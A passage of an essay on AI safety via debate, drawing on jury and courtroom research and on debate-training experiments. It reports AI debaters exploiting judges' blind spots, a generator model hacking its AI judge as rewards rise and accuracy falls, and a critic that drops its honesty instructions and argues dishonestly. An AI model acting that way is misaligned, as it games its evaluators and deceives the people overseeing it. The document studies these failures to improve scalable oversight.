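Coherence is a worse guide when jurors supply the missing parts of a story themselves, as they did with the knife. It also counts against true accounts that are unusual. According to Hastie and Pennington, many jurors think of kidnapping as a stolen child and a ransom note, and they convict less often when a case doesn't match that idea. Extra detail can also mislead jurors. "The driver was speeding because he was late for a flight" is a more complete story than "the driver was speeding," but it can't be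 more probable, because it is true only if the shorter version is also true.

Hastie and Pennington also think jurors give too little attention to the reliability of sources and to weak links between the evidence and the conclusion. That is a serious weakness in a judge of AI debates, since an obfuscated argument can be coherent apart from one bad link. Pardo and Allen's standard of proof, under which jurors compare whole explanations, has the same weakness unless jurors also check the links.

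Jurors may also stop revising a story once they have adopted it. Temple Law School describes how they absorb the facts that fit and minimise or explain away the rest. This resembles Fuller's worry about recognising a familiar pattern too soon, and is a reason to let a judge hear the rival story early.

### Detective debates with one slanted side

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues at Brown University used the necklace mystery and three others to test whether persuasive techniques sway people who judge AI debates. Two AI debaters accused different suspects, only one of whom was guilty. Each debater described the facts, argued its case and gave a rebuttal. The 369 participants each judged one debate without reading the story, and earned a bonus if they named the culprit.

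In most of the debates, one side used one of four techniques:

- anchoring, which here meant building later arguments around facts from the opening statement
- fallacies, such as a false choice between two options
- legal or forensic jargon that added nothing to the argument
- extra length, including one additional supporting reason

The researchers gave each technique to the culprit's accuser in half of these debates and to the innocent suspect's accuser in the other half. This let them separate the effect of the technique from the effect of being right. The first speaker won 66.9% of the time when using a technique and 49.7% of the time when its opponent used one. Half of that gap, 8.6 percentage points, is the average benefit to the side using a technique (95% confidence interval: 2.9 to 14.2 points).

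The estimates for single techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. Each came from only about 75 people, and none was statistically significant. The estimate for length may also partly reflect legitimate persuasion, because the longer version contained an extra reason.

In the untouched debates, though, the first speaker won 70.8% of the time, slightly more often than when using a technique. Only 72 people judged these debates, so the difference could be due to chance. If it isn't, the techniques helped only the second speaker.

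Liu and colleagues had also selected the slanted debates for their effect on AI models. Six models judged each debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved towards the slanted side and none moved away. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore don't measure the average effect of jargon. They may better indicate what happens when a debater first tests its arguments on a stand-in judge, as the debaters did in the experiment by Khan and colleagues.

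### Did the truth have an advantage?

Even in the untouched debates, only about 51% of participants named the culprit, little better than chance. Accuracy was almost the same in the slanted debates because the techniques helped the true accusation as often as the false one. If only dishonest debaters had used the techniques, accuracy would have fallen to roughly 43%.

The truth therefore had no visible advantage for the techniques to remove. This counts against debate, but four puzzles are a poor sample of the questions people might want to settle. Mystery writers try to mislead their readers, and the researchers chose the rival suspect by picking the innocent character readers had most often thought guilty. Among participants who explained their choice, accuracy ranged from 72% for a story about a missing quarterback to 29% for one about a missing briefcase. Nobody judged the mysteries without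 a debate, so we can't tell from the study whether debating made people more or less accurate.

A larger problem is that the opponent never answered the slanted speeches. When Liu and colleagues slanted one side, they rewrote its argument and rebuttal but left the other side's speeches unchanged. The opponent was replying to a version the judge never saw, and had no chance to point out a new fallacy or explain the jargon, though debate relies on that kind of refutation. The study is good evidence that judges are sensitive to style, but it doesn't test whether an alert opponent could protect them. An easy next experiment would be to let the opponent read the slanted speeches and reply.

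The 30% who correctly said which side was slanted were no better than the others at naming the culprit, though they were less likely to have chosen the slanted side (48% against 63%). They answered the question about slant after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had rejected it. Nearly half of those who judged an unaltered debate also reported bias.

Looking for facts that a story has to explain was more useful, at least in the necklace mystery. Of the participants who explained their choice, 29 of the 34 who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. In the quarterback mystery, those who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. Giving judges a checklist focused on physical evidence would therefore help with some questions and not others.

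Speaking order may matter too. Participants were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. But the accuser went first in the same two stories for everyone, so those stories may just have been easier. In *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, Pennington (1982), a different psychologist from the story model's Pennington, found in a mock trial that earlier testimony had more influence. Other work suggested that judges could instead favour the second speaker, so Carro and colleagues had their debaters speak simultaneously. Showing the same debate to some judges in one order and to others in the reverse order would cancel out either effect.

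### Three judges, or seven

Appointing several judges might also reduce the influence of style. Suppose each judge picks the right side 70% of the time. In a panel of three, all are right with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With seven judges, the figure is 87%.

That calculation assumes that the judges make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that jargon impresses all of them. On 80% of questions it plays no part, and each judge is right 80% of the time. On the other 20%, it fools most people, and each judge is right only 30% of the time. A single judge is still right 70% of the time overall, but a panel now performs differently:

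| | One judge | Majority of three | Majority of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 70% | 78% | 87% |
| Shared weakness, ordinary questions | 80% | 90% | 97% |
| Shared weakness, jargon questions | 30% | 22% | 13% |
| Shared weakness, all questions | 70% | 76% | 80% |

Seven judges still look better than one overall. But on the jargon questions, a dishonest debater fools a single judge 70% of the time and a panel of seven 87% of the time. A debater who can steer the argument will take it to those questions.

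Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, warned in a talk abstract, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), that debaters can steer an argument towards a judge's blind spots. He proposed using a jury as a partial remedy. This works if the jurors' errors are mostly unrelated, but voting can make things worse if they share a bias.

Even a very good judge can have enough blind spots for this to matter. Suppose a judge is wrong about 1% of claims, scattered at random, and a dishonest debater could end the debate on any of 200 false claims. The chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of those 200 is 1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 87%. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* looks for debate protocols that stay safe when people are wrong about a small share of questions and nobody knows which ones.

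A jury helps only if some jurors notice what the others miss. Jurors from different backgrounds explained the knife differently, so a mixed jury would at least have had both explanations to consider. AI judges are harder to diversify. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten panels of three from five small models, which judged whether answers were correct. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%. The top judges mostly made the same mistakes, so using three tripled the computation for almost no gain.

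### Counting votes after a debate

Carro and colleagues tested panels of people as well as panels of AI models, and collected judgments from 507 people across five experiments. In the basic experiment, 92 people each judged a debate alone. About 21% switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and 4% switched the other way. People who questioned a single adviser switched in both directions about equally often, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

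The researchers did not assemble real juries to test voting. They took the answers of 216 people who had judged debates in three of the experiments, sorted them into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and counted the votes:

| | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People judging alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

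The gain of 19 percentage points with voting comes partly from arithmetic, because a majority vote exaggerates whichever way individuals lean. Among the 216 people in the groups, about 20% switched to the right answer and 7% switched away from it, a net gain of 13 points. If their accuracy rose from, say, 45% to 58%, the accuracy of majorities of three independent voters would rise from about 43% to 62%, almost exactly the observed result. Most of the gain came from the debate, and voting added a few points to the final accuracy.

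Weighting votes by confidence gave the best result, 65.3%, but that is only two more groups out of 72 than a simple majority got right. It is also unclear whether confident votes should count for more. In the debate judgments that Carro and colleagues analysed, people whose confidence was at least 85 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. In the Brown study, the most confident participants were right less than half the time. If well-told stories raise confidence, as they did for Pennington and Hastie's students, weighting by confidence gives a good storyteller more influence over the result.

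The voting data also show that a majority vote may not correct an error that most of the group shares. Before the debate, Carro and colleagues asked each person a general question, such as whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. When most of a group answered this correctly, the majority vote after the debate was correct 83% of the time. When most answered it incorrectly, the majority vote was correct 42% of the time. Debate had improved these groups too, from 19%, but most of their majority votes were still wrong.

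In another experiment, 127 people read the debate and then discussed the question in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy barely changed, from 63% to 62%. Salerno and colleagues found that discussion helped mock jurors, but only if a lawyer had already explained the flaw in the weaker study. Discussion may help most when someone in the group already has a good argument to share.

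The weaker AI judges showed no comparable gain. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, fell from 72% to 48% after it read debates. For most of the panel tests, Carro and colleagues told AI judges to start with either a true or a false general belief. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, majority votes were right 50.5% of the time before the debate and 53.8% after. That difference could be due to chance, and panels of seven did no better.

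Requiring the three copies to agree reduced their accuracy from 49% to 44%. Judges in the minority changed their answers 54% of the time, compared with 5% for those in the majority. When agreement was optional, minority judges who started with a true belief gave up the right answer 26% of the time, while those who started with a false belief adopted the right answer 18% of the time. This pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge mixed panels from 58% to 64%. The judges in mixed panels also had different invented personalities, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped. The instructions were also awkward, because judges had to argue from an assigned belief but revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

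For now, the sensible design that uses the fewest resources is to collect independent votes from varied judges, without discussion. But these experiments don't test Voudouris's main reason for wanting a jury. The researchers chose the debaters' statements in advance, so the debaters could not search for a claim that every juror would get wrong, as debaters trained against a panel would have reason to do.

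### How often are real juries right?

Courts have used panels of jurors for centuries, but the jurors' accuracy is hard to measure because nobody knows the truth in most cases. DNA tests have exposed some wrongful convictions, though such clear evidence is unusual.

Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, estimated the accuracy of jury verdicts without knowing the right verdict in any case, by using the trial judge's view as a second opinion. In the 1950s, Kalven and Zeisel collected data from more than 3,500 American trials in which judges reported how they would have decided. Excluding hung juries, judge and jury reached the same verdict 80% of the time. In a later study of 290 trials from 2000 and 2001, they agreed 77% of the time. Both convict most defendants, so they would agree 62% of the time by chance.

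If judge and jury are each right with probability *p* and make their mistakes independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

For 77% agreement, *p* is about 87%, and for 80% it is about 89%. The equation has a second solution, in which both are wrong most of the time (13% accuracy for the later study). The agreement rate can't rule this out, so Spencer assumes the higher figure.

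Even so, 87% is probably too high. Judge and jury hear the same witnesses, and a convincing liar may fool both. Suppose both are fooled in 10% of trials and make independent errors in the rest. Then 77% agreement would imply that juries are right only about 76% of the time. The 87% estimate also assumes that judge and jury are equally accurate. If judges are more accurate, as Spencer thinks plausible, juries must be less accurate than 87%.

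Spencer estimated the two kinds of mistake separately, using a more detailed model that also included ratings of how strong the evidence was. Juries in the later study convicted an estimated 25% of innocent defendants and acquitted an estimated 14% of guilty ones. Of the people they convicted, an estimated 10% or so were innocent. This is lower than 25% because most defendants who went to trial were guilty. These estimates are rough, and the 290 trials were not a random sample.

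Other researchers have avoided the problem of not knowing the truth by writing the cases themselves. *Estimating Juror Accuracy, Juror Ability, and the Relationship Between Them* (2011) gave five short cases to 1,318 adults and inferred the correct verdicts from the pattern of their answers. These verdicts matched the law as explained in the judge's instructions. But a verdict can follow the law and still be wrong about what happened if the evidence is misleading.

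AI developers could use Spencer's method on questions whose answers nobody can check by giving each debate to two separate judges, but the judges would need to fail in different ways. Two copies of one model might agree 98% of the time, and the formula would put their accuracy at 99%, even if jargon-filled arguments had fooled both of them in every debate.

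## Unequal advocates and advocates trained to win

Spencer's estimates of jury accuracy don't account for the lawyers. If a defendant's chances depend on which lawyer they have, some verdicts reflect skill at arguing instead of the evidence. AI debate should suffer less from this, because one model can argue both sides. But developers also train that model to win, and it gets far more practice than any lawyer, all in front of the same judge.

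### Lawyers assigned by chance

Lawyers' win rates are usually a poor guide to their skill, since good lawyers may attract strong cases. Abrams and Yoon (2007), in *The Luck of the Draw*, avoided this problem by studying the public defender's office in Las Vegas, which assigned its lawyers to court dates months ahead, before anyone knew which defendants would appear. The study covered 76 lawyers and 11,866 felony cases from 2003 to 2005.

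About 39% of the defendants served time. The rate was 14 percentage points lower for clients of a lawyer at the 90th percentile of ability than for clients of one at the 10th. If all the lawyers had been equally good, differences this large would have arisen by chance less than once in a thousand times, given about 156 cases each. Lawyers with ten years in the office cut the average time behind bars by 17% compared with lawyers in their first year.

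Experience doesn't always help, though. Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh (2026), in *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System*, studied minor criminal charges in Travis County, Texas, where a rotating list assigns lawyers to defendants. Prosecutors or judges dropped 53% of the charges, and having a lawyer at the 90th percentile instead of the 10th raised that share by 6 percentage points. The better lawyers were less experienced and less likely to have attended a top law school.

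The largest effects come from murder cases. In Philadelphia, a clerk assigned every fifth murder defendant who needed a free lawyer to the public defenders, and judges appointed private lawyers for the others. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) followed 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005 and estimated that public defenders reduced the murder conviction rate by 19%, the chance of a life sentence by 62% and the expected time in prison by 24%.

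The raw gaps were smaller than the estimated effects because many defendants changed lawyers. Only 59% of those assigned a public defender still had one at a later hearing, and 16% of the others had one by then. The assignment therefore changed the type of lawyer for only about 44% of defendants, so Anderson and Heaton in effect divided each raw gap by 0.44. For example, expected time in prison was 9.8 years in one group and 11 in the other. Dividing that gap of 1.2 years by 0.44 gives 2.7 years, or 24% of 11. The result for murder convictions is less certain. The raw rates were 54.3% and 56.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the same division gives a reduction of only about 9%. The rest of the reported reduction presumably comes from adjustments for other differences between the defendants.

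Talent may not explain the gap between the two groups of lawyers. The private lawyers got a flat fee for preparing a case, $2,000 if it went to trial, however long they spent on it. The public defenders had salaries and worked in pairs with investigators. Public defenders also did better in San Francisco. Shem-Tov's *Make or Buy?* compared people charged in the same case there and found that having a public defender reduced the chance of prison by 22%.

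None of these studies measured whether the verdicts were correct. A good defence lawyer may win an acquittal for an innocent client or a guilty one, and the court records don't show which. But if two lawyers would get different verdicts on the same charge, one of those verdicts must be wrong.

### Stronger and weaker AI advocates

AI judges' decisions also depend on who is arguing. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, took 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. Four AI models wrote arguments for both sides of each case. Twenty AI judges, some of them the same model on different settings, then chose between arguments by two different advocates. Each advocate was randomly assigned a side, so it should have won about half the time if only the merits mattered. The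 stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and more than 90% of the time.

Some of this influence is legitimate, because a better advocate may notice a point that the judge would have missed. Suttle and Lillis tested this by having GPT-4o, the weakest advocate, argue against itself. One version had a summary of the arguments from the real case, and it won between 56% and 68% of the time before four judges. Content therefore mattered, though the advantage was clear with only one judge. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments. They agreed on only 100, and neither ranked GPT-4o last overall, although the AI judges had. The AI judges were probably responding to something that the graduates didn't value.

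Picking the judge least affected by the advocates' skill would be a mistake. In this study, that judge was GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, with its reasoning turned down. Reversing the order of the two arguments changed its verdict 58% of the time, more often than if it had chosen at random. When it decided a case alone and then read an argument for the other side, it switched 82% of the time. The advocates' skill seems to have affected it least only because it couldn't tell which arguments were better.

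### The same model on both sides

A more skilled advocate for the dishonest side could shrink or even reverse the honest side's advantage in a debate. Suppose the honest debater wins 75% of the time against an equally skilled opponent, which is odds of 3 to 1. Suppose also that the dishonest side has an advocate who would win 70% of evenly balanced cases, or odds of 7 to 3. If the two advantages multiply, the honest side's odds fall to 9 to 7, and it wins only 56% of the time. Against an advocate who would win 90% of balanced cases, it wins 25% of the time.

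Using one model for both sides removes the difference in skill and restores the 75%. Khan and colleagues' hidden-story debates suggest that the figure can rise as both debaters become more persuasive. But truth is only one of the things that make a position easy to argue, and a false explanation may be shorter and more familiar than the true one.

The rules can also favour one role. If Alice writes a solution and Bob then criticises it, Alice has to prepare for every objection, while Bob can read her work and pick the step that looks worst. Giving Bob's job to a copy of Alice doesn't change this. The copy may also be better at attacking solutions than at writing them, so two copies of the same model may not be equally skilled in their roles.

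### Training with a critic

Arnesen and colleagues were the first to show that training models to debate could make a judge more accurate, but they assigned their debaters the answers to defend. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, August 2026) reports an experiment much closer to the original proposal. The experiment tested whether a critic would stop a model from learning to fool its judge. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model tries many problems, an AI judge scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

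The problems were similar to those in a well-known American mathematics competition. Each round worked like this:

1. Alice, the generator, writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob, the critic, reads it and writes a critique, with a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words depending on the run.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight separate times on whether Alice's answer is right.
4. Alice's reward is her share of the votes, and Bob gets the rest. If six votes favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

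Alice and Bob were the same model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and training improved it in both roles. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. Alice started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

In the comparison condition, Alice had no critic. A third version had no judge either, and rewarded Alice for matching the answer key. The other two versions used the key only to measure accuracy, since debate is meant for questions that have no key. The best results on problems outside the training set were:

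| What determined Alice's reward | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed 2.1 points, or about 45%, of the 4.7-point gap between the first and last rows. This gain is small, and it is less certain than the statistics imply because they were calculated as if repeated attempts at the same problem were independent.

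The difference after the peak matters more, because developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked and need a method that is still safe if they train for too long. Without a critic, Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell, a sign of judge hacking. The judge's written assessments also became less careful, shrinking from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

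Slower training may explain part of this stability. To keep training steady with two players, the researchers made each adjustment to the model a quarter of the usual size, and only half of the training examples taught Alice to write solutions. This would delay judge hacking even if Bob were useless. A run without a critic at the same slow pace would help separate the two explanations. Early tests give some evidence that Bob's training mattered, since a critic that didn't learn gave results no better than having no critic.

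The researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning privately and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, Alice hacked this judge very quickly. Bob's critique slowed the hacking, and letting Alice reply to the critique slowed it further. With both, Alice became almost as accurate as she had been with the normal judge and a single critique. Her reply made no difference with the normal judge.

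### Instructions against incentives

One version of Bob's instructions told him that his first duty was to the truth and that he should confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but by the end he rarely conceded anything and behaved just like a Bob instructed to make the strongest case against Alice. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she likewise obeyed at first, then learned to ignore the instruction because right answers won more often.

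In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about the same experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept Bob's dishonesty as part of the design. They compare him to a highly motivated defence attorney who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. Developers discard Bob after training and keep only Alice's first answer, so his lies do no harm as long as they push her towards correct solutions. The comparison is imperfect because defence attorneys may not lie to the court and can lose their licences if they do. Bob was instructed to be honest but was not penalised for lying, and his dishonesty is a reason to doubt that a code of conduct for debaters would work unless the reward enforces it.

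### Why the critic needed a word limit

In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and he began winning almost every debate, because the judge gave too much weight to length. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, Alice's accuracy collapsed. If Alice loses nearly every time, a right answer earns hardly more reward than a wrong one, so she can't learn mathematics from the rewards. Kenton and colleagues think a hacked judge is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

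The word limit fixed the balance between Alice and Bob, but Bob still quibbled over the wording of problems and relied on emphatic language, especially when he had 150 words. He also pointed out some real gaps in Alice's solutions. A drawback of the limit is that explaining a subtle mistake may take more than 150 words.

Better critiques might not be enough either. In a side experiment, the researchers used the answer key to train Bob alone, and he learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. But when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth, he improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to persuade.

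Courts limit length as well. Under the US Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, each side's main brief can normally have up to 13,000 words, and the side that appealed can add a reply half as long. These limits save judges' time and stop a rich litigant from swamping a poor one. They give both sides the same space for their main arguments, whereas the DeepMind limit restricted only Bob's critique, which handicapped the player with the easier job. A court could hardly handicap one litigant this way, but AI debaters have no right to equal treatment, so developers can choose whatever limits produce the best answers.

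### Rising accuracy and worse verdicts

A smaller experiment by Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau (2026) had a similar design but a less reassuring result. They trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, on competition mathematics, with a much weaker model as the judge. The solutions became more accurate during training, and improved more with a critic than without one. But the critic learned to condemn everything harshly, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

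The model could still learn from such a bad judge, presumably because right answers still won more often than wrong ones, as they did with the strict judge in the example about standards of proof. The model would stop improving if the critic became so effective that right answers won no more often than wrong ones, as seems to have happened in DeepMind's runs without a word limit.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own result mainly to task difficulty. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems and judge most solutions before training. They think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken it by restricting how long it could reason. DeepMind used harder problems and more capable models, so Alice still had mathematics to learn and Bob had real mistakes to find.

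That is plausible, because a critic that rarely sees a mistake can win only by inventing one. But nobody has tested it, and the two experiments differed in other ways. For instance, the Qwen critic could write several times as much as DeepMind's Bob, and Bob also hacked its judge when it had no word limit. Wells and colleagues also reported only one training run of each kind. Running DeepMind's experiment on easy problems, with the word limit, would show whether difficulty is the reason.

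### Lawyers who know the judge

The closest parallel to judge hacking in the courts is the advantage of appearing in court often. In a 1974 essay, *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, the legal scholar Marc Galanter contrasted "repeat players," such as insurance companies and prosecutors, with "one-shotters," such as an injured driver who sues once in a lifetime. Repeat players know what to expect, build relationships with court officials, and can give up a weak case to avoid a ruling that would hurt them later. Abrams and Yoon cite research finding that experienced lawyers also win more often in the US Supreme Court, but caution that such studies can't separate lawyers' skill from their choice of cases.

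The DeepMind experiment suggests why knowing a judge is so useful. When the researchers trained Alice on only a fifth of the problems, what she learned about pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than what she learned about mathematics. They suggest that the judge's weaknesses vary little from problem to problem, while the mathematics changes. An insurance company's lawyer is in a similar position, with new facts in every case but often the same judge.

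Even so, the training results don't show how often lawyers exploit judges this way. Alice and Bob received a score for every attempt, from a judge that never learned from its mistakes. A trial lawyer may wait months for one verdict, and a jury gives no reasons and disbands after the trial. Judges talk to each other and remember who has misled them, and higher courts can correct their mistakes. The risk should be greatest in small specialist courts, where a few lawyers constantly appear before the same few judges. Where courts assign judges at random, researchers could look for this exploitation by checking whether lawyers do better before judges they know well.

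The results would apply much more directly to a court that used an AI model as its judge, one of the possibilities Suttle and Lillis had in mind. Any litigant with access to the same model could test a thousand versions of a brief and file the one the model rated highest. The other side would need the same access and enough money to do likewise, and even then both briefs might rely more on the model's weaknesses than on the law. Replacing the model regularly, or keeping secret which one will decide a case, would make this kind of testing less useful.
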